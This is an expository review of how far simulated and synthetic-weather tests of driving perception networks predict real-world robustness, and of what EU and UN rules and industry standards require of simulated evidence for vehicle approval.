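Fully rendered images add a further problem, because some networks cope better than others with their artificial look. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, which compares two families of image classifier, ConvNeXt and Swin. They paired networks of nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. They rendered 92 everyday objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting, changing the object's angle, its size, the camera's position or what stood in front of the object.

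ConvNeXt did better than Swin on the rendered images in all five pairs. In one pair, ConvNeXt scored 83.1% on ImageNet and Swin 83.2%, but in the rendered kitchen ConvNeXt scored 27.7% and Swin 22.1%. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt adapts better to the simulated domain. However, the kitchen average includes odd angles and blocked views, so part of the difference could come from ConvNeXt being more robust to those. ConvNeXt still had a smaller advantage when objects were at full size and in plain view: the largest ConvNeXt had the right answer among its top five guesses for 93.8% of images, and the largest Swin for 90.5%.

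If a developer ranks networks by their scores in simulated rain, a network that is more accurate in easy conditions can appear more robust to rain than it is. To avoid this, Ruiz and colleagues count only the images that a network classifies correctly in an easy reference condition, and measure how many of them it still classifies correctly after the change. Suppose one network recognizes 90 of 100 objects at full size and 72 when they are small, and another recognizes 60 and then 48. Each keeps 80% of its correct answers, so they are equally robust by this measure, although their raw scores fall by 18 and 12 points.

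By this measure, ConvNeXt was on average more robust to changes of angle and size, and Swin to heavily blocked views. The correction is incomplete because it scores each network on a different set of images. The 60 objects that the weaker network recognizes are probably the easier ones, which inflates its score. Comparing the networks only on objects that both recognize would remove that bias.

Ruiz and colleagues made one comparison with real photographs, in which they blanked out patches of ImageNet pictures. Swin was again more robust once most of the picture was gone. They did not test the results for angle and size on real objects, and they warn that insights from simulated data can be hard to generalize to the real world.

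### Thresholds from synthetic weather

Pettersen and Zhu measured how much bad weather a detector can tolerate, which is closer to what an invariance claim requires than a ranking is. They strengthened a weather filter in steps of 2.5% until the detector first failed. The method needs no labels because it uses the detector's output on the clear photograph as the reference. They tested 100 photographs, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and averaged the filter strength at first failure.

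For Faster R-CNN in fog, the average failure threshold was 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on the detector becomes dangerous above that level. But the average is a poor safety limit because the thresholds for single photographs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If they follow a bell curve, the detector fails below 70% on half the photographs and below about 40% on one in 20. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that the average may need to be combined with this spread.

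Some of the thresholds reflect the filters more than the detectors. With the snow filter, every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the first step of 2.5%, then rose again as the snow got heavier. With the rain filter, confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the filters because all the detectors reacted at the same filter strengths.

They did not check the thresholds on real weather, and say the filters first need calibrating against weather measurements. The Ingolstadt recordings of a dummy in slowly clearing fog would suit this well. A developer could find the visibility at which a detector loses the real dummy, then apply the filter to the clear image from the same position and find the strength at which the detector loses the dummy there.

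Pettersen and Zhu's results for darkness show why synthetic tests need to be checked against real images. Their four detectors withstood 89% to 99% of the darkening filter on average, and they conclude that the detectors can work through the night. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real images from ACDC. The largest loss came at night, when the score fell by up to 62.9%.

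The two studies used different detectors and training data, and a filter percentage does not measure a loss in score, so comparing them does not prove a missed sensitivity. Mahin and colleagues' clear images come from a different dataset, BDD100K, so the losses they report include the effect of different streets and cameras. But the results differ in the direction one would expect from a filter that darkens the noise along with the picture.

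In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that find traffic cones for a driverless race car. Extra training on synthetic bad weather raised the average threshold from 83.9% to 89.6%. A later version, also trained on real images of bad weather, scored slightly lower. A test in real rain would show whether the real images did not help or helped in ways that can't be measured with the filters.

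### Newer benchmarks and 3D detection

Someone could replicate the segmentation study for object detectors by adding synthetic weather to the clear test images in Mahin and colleagues' data and scoring the same networks on them. But five detectors are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, since even an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting networks, takes more care than most with its synthetic weather. It adjusts the strength of rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real rainy and snowy photographs. The paper states that this checks appearance, not whether robustness rankings transfer to real weather. It also keeps corruptions that rank the networks similarly, because similar rankings can have different causes. The same caution applies to frost and fog.

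The usual tests for detectors that locate objects in 3D from lidar and camera data are KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which apply 27 synthetic corruptions to the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses both to compare detectors. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C and 442 real samples from DENSE, a dataset recorded in northern Europe. The real samples were recorded in fog with a visibility of 20 to 100 m, and the paper uses them to check that its method generalizes, not to validate the synthetic fog.

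The same two datasets could serve that purpose if someone ran a few dozen published 3D detectors on both. The comparison would also need clear-weather scans from DENSE as the baseline for real fog, because KITTI was recorded with a different car and different sensors. Researchers could then compare how much performance each detector loses in real fog and in synthetic fog.

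## Do passes and failures carry over when the whole vehicle drives?

KITTI and DENSE are fixed recordings, so the next image is the same whether or not a detector finds a pedestrian. In a moving car, the network's output affects steering and braking, which determine what the camera records next. Engineers call this a closed loop. The loop can amplify a small perception error until the car leaves the road, or correct the error before it matters.

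### How the loop changes an error

Suppose that rain makes a lane-keeping network push the car $b$ = 2 cm to the right at every step. The car also steers back, removing a share $c$ of its distance $e$ from the lane's center:

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-c)\,e + b.$$

The car's distance from the lane center settles at $b/c$, where $b$ is the error added at each step and $c$ is the fraction of the distance the car removes per step. Suppose the error is 2 cm per step. If the car removes 10% of the distance per step, it ends up 20 cm off center, which is harmless. If it removes only 2%, it drifts toward 100 cm off center, and a car 1.8 m wide leaves a lane 3.5 m wide.

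Planning and control can also compensate for errors. Two detectors can have identical AP and each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, but differ in how the misses are spread over time. The tracking software fills the gaps when one detector misses isolated frames, but when the other misses one whole second in every ten, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m during each gap.

An invariance test that scores single frames can therefore pass a change that causes a crash and fail one that has no effect on driving. Recording the longest unbroken run of misses in dry and rainy scenes would catch some of these cases. In a closed loop, however, the car receives different images in the two drives once its steering commands differ, so the developer can't compare the drives frame by frame and has to compare outcomes, such as the closest distance to the pedestrian.

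### One small car in four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared real driving with three kinds of partly or fully simulated test. They used a small indoor car with a camera and a depth sensor, and two driving systems. One was a network trained on real camera images to steer directly. The other found obstacles with the depth sensor and passed their positions to separate planning and control software.

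In the first mode, pure simulation, both the car and its sensors were virtual. In the second, a real car drove while the simulator generated all its sensor data from the car's tracked position. The third mode, mixed reality, inserted virtual obstacles into the real sensor data. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and track | Real driving | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
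|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 |

Pure simulation produced both false failures and false passes. On the hard track, a camera system failed in simulation but drove perfectly in reality, and a depth-sensor system passed in simulation but failed half its real runs. In the new room, the camera system passed in simulation but failed every real run.

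The simulated car turned left in a circle with a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. Using a real car removed this error, but the camera system still failed all five runs on the hard track when given simulated images.

The researchers then bypassed perception in the depth-sensor system by giving its planner the obstacles' true positions. The system completed all eight runs on the hard track, both in simulation and in reality, and the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. Because the real failures also disappeared, perception probably caused them. With eight runs each, a change from four failures to none would occur by chance about 8% of the time, but the closer paths also suggest that perception was the cause. The researchers conclude that differences in perception affected driving more than differences in the car's motion did.

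Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row, partly because it keeps much of the scene real, including the floor, lane markings and background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, mixed images with obstacles scored 0.93 against real ones, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. But with two obstacles 1.6 m away, the boxes around the virtual and real obstacles overlapped by only 29%. The match on the hard depth-sensor track is also weak evidence, since four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%.

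The change of room resembles an invariance test, and the simulation did not reveal the camera system's sensitivity to it. But the new room had a different track, narrower lane markings, different obstacle positions and a new background, so the result can't show which of these changes the camera system was sensitive to.

None of the tests varied the weather, and the car drove at less than walking pace. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that physical tests on scaled vehicles do not by themselves show that results transfer to full-size ones. The car's motion may matter much more at full size. For example, with typical tire grip, a car braking from 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop on a dry road and 20 m on a wet one. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's simple graphics may also have exaggerated the effect of perception. They expect similar problems with full-size cars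 and better simulators, though not to the same degree.

### Corrupted images on a moving car

An earlier study came closer to an invariance test. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16 scale car and its simulated copy around the same track while a program altered the camera images in real time. They tested three lane-keeping network designs with 19 synthetic corruptions, each at five strengths, for one lap per combination. The table totals the laps each car completed without leaving the track.

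| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Passed in simulation | Passed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, frost, snow and rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and color saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The totals for synthetic weather are similar, but both cars failed so often that the test could hardly reveal a difference. The gap is much larger for brightness, contrast and color, where 40% of laps passed in simulation and 16% in reality. A developer relying on the simulation would have missed part of the networks' sensitivity to these changes.

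In Stocco and colleagues' tests, simulated passes carried over to reality less often than simulated failures. They separately list 86 simulated passes, two fewer than the table, and 25 of those failed in reality. Combined with the table's real passes, that count implies that 71% of simulated passes and about 91% of simulated failures carried over. The track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* showed the opposite pattern, but unsafe cases were rare in that study's simulations, whereas 72% of Stocco and colleagues' real laps with corrupted images failed. Neither study's percentages are therefore a general measure of how far a developer can trust a pass.

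On uncorrupted images, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and real cars. However, their positions in the lane differed significantly, and the real car corrected its course more often and more sharply. Judged by steering predictions alone, the simulation would have seemed accurate. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response may explain the difference.

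They also found a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. They ran each network many times on the same image, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measured how much its steering varied. Repeating only the passes with above-median variation would have required 42 physical tests instead of 86 and revealed 21 of the 25 real failures. It would have missed the other four, so low variation doesn't prove that a pass is safe.

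The study has two limits as evidence about invariance. The researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so the simulated results do not come from the network that drove the real car. They also used the same kind of filter to create rain in both settings, so the experiment does not show whether simulated rain has the same effect as real rain.

### Full-size vehicles

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* used a full-size car in 2020, and its results show that real drives can vary widely even without deliberate changes to the weather. In one test, the simulated car came within 4.8 m of the dummy pedestrian, while the closest distance in five real runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of this variation came from the test setup, because an operator started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

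The standard deviation of those five distances is 3.9 m. With that much variation, comparing one dry run with one wet run would show almost nothing about the effect of rain. Measuring that effect to within 1 m at 95% confidence would take about 117 runs in each weather, or 40 to 60 hours of testing in total at 10 to 15 minutes per run.

The researchers also measured the dummy's actual timing in four of the real runs and simulated each run five times with that timing. The real paths still differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 on a scale that measures the worst deviation in meters or seconds. The repeated simulations also differed from one another, by 1 to 4, although the simulator was deterministic. The researchers attribute this variation to the driving software or its connection to the simulator. A developer should therefore repeat simulated tests too.

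A failure can also carry over for a different reason. In one test that was unsafe in simulation, two of the four real runs were also unsafe. One was the collision, which the researchers traced to perception. In the other, the planner switched between yielding and overtaking. Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that perception behaved the same way in both settings.

In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) tested a street-legal two-seater in mixed reality. Their program inserted virtual pedestrians and obstacles into the live camera images, so they could test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. To check the method, they placed a real obstacle and its virtual copy at the same position. The regions the perception network marked as obstacles overlapped by 84% on average. The car stopped without a collision in both cases, but its final positions differed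 by an average of 1.09 m.

The control software tolerated the perception difference in this test, but an error of 1 m could change the outcome if a pedestrian were closer. The check also covered only stationary obstacles. Shen and colleagues could not safely stage the pedestrian crossings in the real world, so the accuracy of the simulation results for those crossings is unknown.

Inserting the objects also added almost 0.1 seconds between the camera and the brakes for one of the two driving systems. That system drove at 2 m/s, so the car travelled about 20 cm in this time, but at 50 km/h it would travel about 1.4 m. A system could therefore fail a mixed-reality test at road speed only because of this delay. If the delay is the same in dry and rainy tests, part of its effect cancels out of the sensitivity.

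### When simulators disagree

Developers who cannot repeat a test physically sometimes repeat it in another simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system for drivers in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They searched for cases in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected. Only 34% of the 229 cases found in PreScan were still unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC were still unsafe in PreScan.

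The scene contained only a straight road and one pedestrian, with no buildings or shadows. Of the 151 PreScan cases that became safe, 106 changed because the car and pedestrian no longer came close enough, and 45 because the system now detected the pedestrian. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues did not test different weather. They also did not compare either simulator with reality, so their results can't show which was more accurate.

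Newer work uses agreement between simulators to filter out false alarms. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On average, only 47% of the failures found with one simulator also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators at once raised this share to 70%. They assume that a failure in all three is a true defect, but do not test this on a real car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping network's failures better than either did alone. But those failures occurred in a simulated copy, so this study does not compare simulation with reality either.

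When two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong about reality. Their agreement is weak evidence if they are likely to share the same errors. If a system fails in two separately built simulators, a rendering fault in one of them is unlikely to be the cause, so agreement is a reasonable check for false alarms. Agreement on a pass is much weaker evidence, because both simulators may leave out the same effect, such as drops on the lens. On the small car's hard track, pure simulation and the real car with simulated sensors agreed on all five failures of the camera system, but both were wrong because they used the same simulated images.

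### Separating perception from driving

A whole-vehicle test in rain measures more than perception, because wet roads also lengthen braking distance. Even a car with perfect perception may stop closer to a pedestrian than it would on a dry road. A developer could separate the two effects by extending the small-car experiment that bypassed perception, driving the car in both dry weather and rain, first with its own perception and then with the true position of every obstacle.

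Suppose the car stops 6 m from a dummy on a dry road, whether it is given true obstacle positions or uses its own perception. In rain, it stops 5 m away with true positions and 2 m away with its own perception. Grip and braking then account for 1 m of the lost distance, and perception for the other 3 m. Repeating the four drives in simulation would show whether the simulator reproduces the 3 m loss, which is the evidence needed for a claim about perception. None of these studies has done this for weather. The method also needs a driving system with a separate perception stage. A network that steers directly from camera images has no list of obstacles to replace, so the developer can measure only the combined effect.

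## What do regulators and standards require of simulated evidence?

A manufacturer of driverless cars can include simulated drives in the evidence it submits for approval. The authority then has to decide whether to trust the simulator, a decision regulators call a credibility assessment. The assessment covers the toolchain (the simulation programs and models that produced the results) and the data and people behind it. It supports an invariance claim only if it would expose a simulator that matches reality on average but gets the effect of a condition such as rain wrong.

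### The rules in late 2026

The main binding text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving the automated driving systems of driverless vehicles in the European Union. Its rules on simulation are in Annex III, Part 4. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated parking but did not change Part 4.

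The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules voted for a regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by late January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States that belong to a different treaty.

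### What the EU requires in writing

The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" and maintain it for as long as it uses the toolchain. The handbook explains the purpose of the simulated tests and the models' assumptions and limits. It also lists the scenarios in which the manufacturer checked the simulator and the limits of each scenario's settings. The manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain whose results it submits, trace each result to its version, and show that the people who validate and use the toolchain are competent.

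The European Commission also requires a justification that "the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective". If the objective is to show that rain doesn't matter, the relevant tolerance is on the effect of rain, so a strict assessor could use this clause to ask for that tolerance.

Another clause requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs "in the same manner" in scenarios that were not used for validation. Taken literally, this means that a manufacturer that checked its simulator only in dry weather would have to know that it is just as accurate in rain. Recordings made in dry weather can't show that, and the regulation gives no method for establishing it.

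### How the EU rules compare simulation with reality

The manufacturer first chooses what to measure. The regulation's examples include the detection rate, the vehicle's position over time and the moment it starts to brake. The manufacturer then chooses a measure of agreement between the simulated and real values, sets a threshold for it and shows that the toolchain meets the threshold. Part 4 contains no numerical threshold.

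The manufacturer also has some choice about which parts of the toolchain to compare with reality. The regulation accepts validation of "one or more" of the model of the surroundings (which includes the weather), the sensor models, the vehicle model, or a combination of them. A check of the combined system can therefore replace a separate check of the simulated rain.

The validation scenarios must cover the operational design domain as far as possible, so if a car is meant to drive in rain, some of the scenarios should be rainy. But the manufacturer doesn't have to report the rainy results separately, and an average over all scenarios can hide them. Suppose a manufacturer validates its simulator on 100 scenarios, 90 dry and 10 rainy, each with the same number of pedestrians.

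| Share of pedestrians found | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 90 dry scenarios | 80% | 81% |
| 10 rainy scenarios | 79% | 70% |
| All 100 scenarios | 79.9% | 79.9% |

The overall detection rates are identical in simulation and reality, so the toolchain would meet any threshold for agreement between the averages. But rain lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points in reality and by only one in simulation. The EU rules require the toolchain to be validated for its intended use, not for each attribute. They give an assessor grounds to ask about rain, but a manufacturer can comply without comparing the simulated and real effects of rain.

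One required check, the sensitivity analysis, could draw attention away from the problem. The manufacturer has to vary the simulator's settings and see how much the results change, then calibrate the most influential settings most carefully and pay particular attention to their uncertainty. In the example, going from dry to rain hardly changes the simulated result, so the analysis would rank the rain settings as unimportant. Because of the simulator's error, the manufacturer would then have a reason not to examine its rain more closely. Comparing the ranking with a few real recordings in rain would reveal this, but Part 4 describes the analysis only as a check on the simulation.

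### Uncertainty and safety margins

The regulation is more demanding about uncertainty. The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and the way the model represents reality, and calculate how it affects the simulated results. Depending on the outcome, the manufacturer must add a safety margin. It must also aim to separate irreducible random variation from a lack of knowledge that more measurements can reduce.

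In an invariance test, the size of the margin depends on whether the uncertainty refers to the dry and rainy scores separately or to the difference between them. Errors in the two scores can add up, so a margin based on each score separately may use up the whole tolerance. A margin based on the measured error in the difference can be much smaller. A manufacturer therefore benefits from checking the effect of rain itself, as long as the authority requires a margin for the difference and not just for the two scores.

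The regulation suggests comparing different modeling approaches, where possible, to estimate the uncertainty in the model's structure. The manufacturer would have to compare them in rain as well, since Cabon and colleagues' two renderings of the KITTI streets gave nearly the same results in clear weather but differed on the effect of rain. Even then, the comparison can't reveal an effect that both models leave out.

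### What the authority may repeat

The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, and may also audit the manufacturer and carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. Under the regulation, the authority may not substitute its own judgment for the manufacturer's about the expertise of the manufacturer's team.

In its 2026 rules for automated parking, the European Commission instead leaves it to the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria for the tests. The manufacturer sets the threshold for a simulator's accuracy, and the authority reviews the reasons for it.

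A physical test by the authority would show that the simulated rain was wrong only if it included matching dry and wet runs. A few runs could reveal a large effect, such as a detector that fails to detect most pedestrians in spray. They could easily miss a moderate effect, because results varied so much between repeated runs in the full-size track tests with a dummy pedestrian.

After approval, the manufacturer must report each year that it has found no inconsistency between the system's performance on the road and the performance assessed beforehand. This could eventually uncover a missed sensitivity, but only after people have been exposed to it. The yearly figures are also overall rates per hour or per kilometer, which can hide the effect of a single condition. If it rains for 10% of the driving time and safety-related events are twice as frequent in rain, the overall rate is only 10%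 higher than if rain had no effect.

### The Commission's guidance and its aerospace models

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), published by the Commission's research service, sets out acceptable ways to comply with the regulation. Its suggestions are voluntary and add no requirements. According to the guidance, validation alone can't establish credibility, because it covers a limited range of conditions and real data are hard to obtain, so the assessment also looks at management, training and the origin of the data.

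Much of the guidance's detail comes from aerospace, including scales adapted from NASA. One rates how well a developer has characterized uncertainty, from 0 for no evidence to 4 for a statistical analysis of the results. These scales measure how thorough the work was, so a carefully documented simulator that models rain incorrectly could still score well on most of them.

A scale adapted from a European project on certifying helicopters by simulation is more useful here. At its lowest level, simulation only familiarizes engineers with the system and receives no credit toward approval. At the next level, engineers use it to choose critical test points. With "partial credit", simulation counts for some of the test conditions but physical tests are still necessary, and with "full credit" it replaces them. An authority could apply this scale to weather by giving a simulator credit for dry roads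 and none for rain until the manufacturer has checked the effect of rain. The scale doesn't require authorities to divide conditions this way, but doing so would come closer to validation by attribute than anything in the regulation.

The guidance also uses a NASA table to decide how closely to examine a simulator. The less real data there is, the more a decision depends on the simulation, and the stricter the assessment should be. The result depends on how the manufacturer defines "the real environment". Suppose a manufacturer has thousands of hours of real driving in dry weather and none in rain. If it defines the environment as "public roads", it has ample data and the simulator's influence is negligible. But for a claim of invariance to rain, the right definition is "public roads in rain", because the claim is about driving in rain. The manufacturer then has no real data, and the simulation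 may be the only evidence.

Chen and Negrut found that the sim-to-real gap depends on the network as well as the simulator, but Ciuffo and colleagues treat credibility as a property of the simulator, regardless of the driving system it tests. The EU regulation also lets a manufacturer reuse documents and results from earlier credibility assessments. This is sensible for a model of the brakes, but for perception the earlier results may no longer apply once the network has changed.

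### What the UN rules add

The UN rules grew out of guidelines that combine simulation with track tests and driving on public roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records a July 2024 proposal to turn later guidelines into binding provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. A UN regulation on driver assistance already has an annex on this subject, with almost the same title as the EU's Part 4.

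UN News (2026) describes the new regulation's credibility criteria for virtual test tools as strict, though strict criteria need not set fixed numbers. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The law firm Sidley similarly reads the draft of the parallel global regulation as a "safety assurance" approach that doesn't rely on explicit performance metrics.

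Under such rules, the safety case has to establish that simulated rain has the right effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an amendment, proposed two weeks before the June vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Manufacturers would have to disclose known omissions, such as a simulator's inability to put drops on the lens, and an assessor could then refuse to accept that simulator's results for rain. The requirement wouldn't catch errors that nobody has noticed, which are the usual reason simulation tests miss a sensitivity.

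According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the documents, the United Kingdom listed mismatches in Regulation No. 185 on 30 September 2026, including requirements that have no specific assessment provision. The next day, the European Commission presented an outlook on the credibility and testing provisions, including items that need further consideration. Separately, the UN is discussing virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations, and one proposal builds on Regulation No. 185. If countries adopt it, a weakness in the credibility assessment would matter more, because fewer physical tests would remain to catch the simulator's errors.

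### Industry standards

The EU regulation bases part of its assessment on ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software. As Ciuffo and colleagues summarize, Part 8, clause 11 of that standard classifies software tools by whether an error in the tool can introduce or hide a fault, and by how likely someone is to notice the error. A rain simulator can hide a fault by wrongly reporting a pass. If the developer repeats the tests on real data, someone will probably notice the error, and the tool needs no special qualification. If the error is likely to go unnoticed, the tool falls into the class that needs the most qualification. This gives developers a good reason to collect real data, but the clause is mainly about tools that malfunction, and a simulator that leaves out lens drops by design is working as specified.

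Four newer documents are more relevant. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, such as a detector that misses a person in heavy rain. Its clauses 9 to 11 cover how to plan verification and validation and how to evaluate known and unknown scenarios, with simulation as one possible method. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including its training and test data, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and validation of whole automated driving systems. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the tests and pass marks.

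A safety argument that relies on simulated rain assumes that this rain affects the network as real rain does. If the developer states that assumption in a safety case of the kind UL 4600 requires, an assessor can ask for evidence and may find that the simulated rain is inaccurate. If the safety case claims only that "the simulator is validated", a match on average between simulated and real data will seem to support it.

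### Should the rules set a number?

Ciuffo and colleagues defend the lack of thresholds by arguing that simulators differ so much in structure and purpose that it is "practically impossible" to give meaningful measures and limits for every combination. The French fog trials support this view, since the kind of error the simulated fog caused depended on the chosen tolerance and box overlap. A fixed score can also become a target, as the realism score did in the UrbanTwin challenge.

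The case against this flexibility is that the manufacturer chooses the metric, the scenarios and the threshold, and has a commercial interest in passing. It can pick an easy combination after seeing the results, since Part 4 doesn't require it to fix the threshold before collecting the real data. Two authorities could also accept very different evidence for similar cars. A small authority may lack the simulation expertise to review the reasons for a threshold.

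For the safety of the whole vehicle, EU regulation gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, but a manufacturer may use another criterion if it can justify it. A similar default for simulators would give authorities a starting point without forcing one number on every use.

But what the threshold applies to matters more than its size. In the example with 100 scenarios, a threshold of one percentage point on the overall detection rate would accept the simulator, but a threshold of five points on the *effect of rain* would reject it, because the simulated effect is wrong by ten. Similarly, Reway's metric G, which he offers for approval procedures, can't reveal that rain is simulated wrongly if an authority calculates it over dry and rainy tests together. Regulators could therefore leave the threshold to the manufacturer and still require a separate comparison for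 each attribute for which a simulated pass is to count as evidence.

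## When can a pass in simulation count as assurance evidence?

Requiring manufacturers to compare simulation with reality separately for each attribute would hold them to a stricter standard than most researchers apply to their own work. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies. About 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% report some form of validation or measurement. But most of these checks are narrow. The survey sorts the measurements into four families: the output of sensors and perception, the behavior of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use more than one family, and only three use all four.

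Measurements from one family can show that simulated images have become more realistic, but not that the improvement changes any test result. Nor do measurements from several families show this, unless the researchers trace an error from one family to the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a test result near a braking threshold. The 94% figure is also of little use for judging invariance, because the survey's categories don't separate comparisons of scores from comparisons of sensitivities.

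They conclude that evidence has to fit the claim and the decision that depends on it. Simulated results that are good enough for finding faults may not be good enough for comparing two versions of a system, deciding whether it passes, or estimating its risk on the road. An argument for counting a simulated pass as evidence therefore has to start by stating exactly what claim the pass is meant to support.

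### An exact claim

"The detector is invariant to rain at night" is too vague to test. A more exact claim would be that, on lit city streets at night, rain of up to 20 mm per hour lowers the share of pedestrians the detector finds by at most five percentage points on average. The claim also has to specify the detector version, the camera and the maximum distance to a pedestrian, say 50 m. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply. The developer needs a separate limit for false detections, since rain could make the detector report people who aren't there without changing how many real pedestrians it finds.

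*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case with requirements of this kind for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians on rural roads. Its radar detects an object ahead, and a network decides from the camera image whether the object is a person. When a collision is less than four seconds away, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and report at most one false pedestrian per 1,000 images. Another requirement limits runs of misses. In 99% of five-image sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image.

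All the test evidence for SMIRK comes from the simulator Pro-SiVIC, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK "shall never be used in a real vehicle". Their claim covers only simulated roads, so they don't need to show that their results transfer to real ones. The claim may not hold in another simulator, since results from Pro-SiVIC and PreScan often differed on which cases were unsafe.

The method that Borg and colleagues followed for their safety case calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence, but none of these extends the safety claim to real roads. They also warn that simulated training data particularly limit the validity of negative examples, the images used to train a network to recognize what is *not* a pedestrian. Real streets contain far more objects that a network could mistake for a person than simulated ones do, so a false-detection rate measured in simulation may be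 even less likely to hold on real roads than a miss rate.

### Conditions on the simulator

A claim about simulated streets can be extended to real ones only if all five conditions hold. Two of them concern the simulator.

The simulation has to reproduce every effect of rain at night that could matter to the detector. To gather evidence for this, the developer can list what rain does to the images in real recordings from the production camera, then compare a measurement of each effect with its simulated counterpart. Suitable measurements include the brightness of the wet road under headlights and the share of the image blurred by drops on the windshield. The condition fails if the detector misses a real pedestrian because of something the simulator can't render. Improving another part of the simulation doesn't compensate for this. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a more accurate sensor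 model can coexist with unrealistic road users, such as pedestrians who never open an umbrella.

The simulated test also has to fail networks known to be sensitive to real rain. The size of their losses matters as much as the number of networks. A network that loses 40 percentage points in real rain will probably fail in almost any simulated rain, but a developer is more likely to ship one that loses eight points. The developer can create networks with small losses by retraining the detector several times, adding more rainy images each time, and measuring each version in real rain. If a version that loses clearly more than the tolerance on real data passes in simulation, a pass by the detector itself is weak evidence.

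### Conditions on the comparison with reality

The developer has to measure the gap between simulation and real data on both dry and rainy nights, because a close match on dry nights alone is no evidence about rain. The comparison fails if one of the four sets of images (real and simulated, dry and rainy) uses a different camera, a different labeling rule or an older version of the network than the other three.

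The change in the gap can also be too uncertain to show whether the real loss is within the tolerance. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving the verdict unresolved in such cases. The developer can then see where to collect more real data, which a pass would hide.

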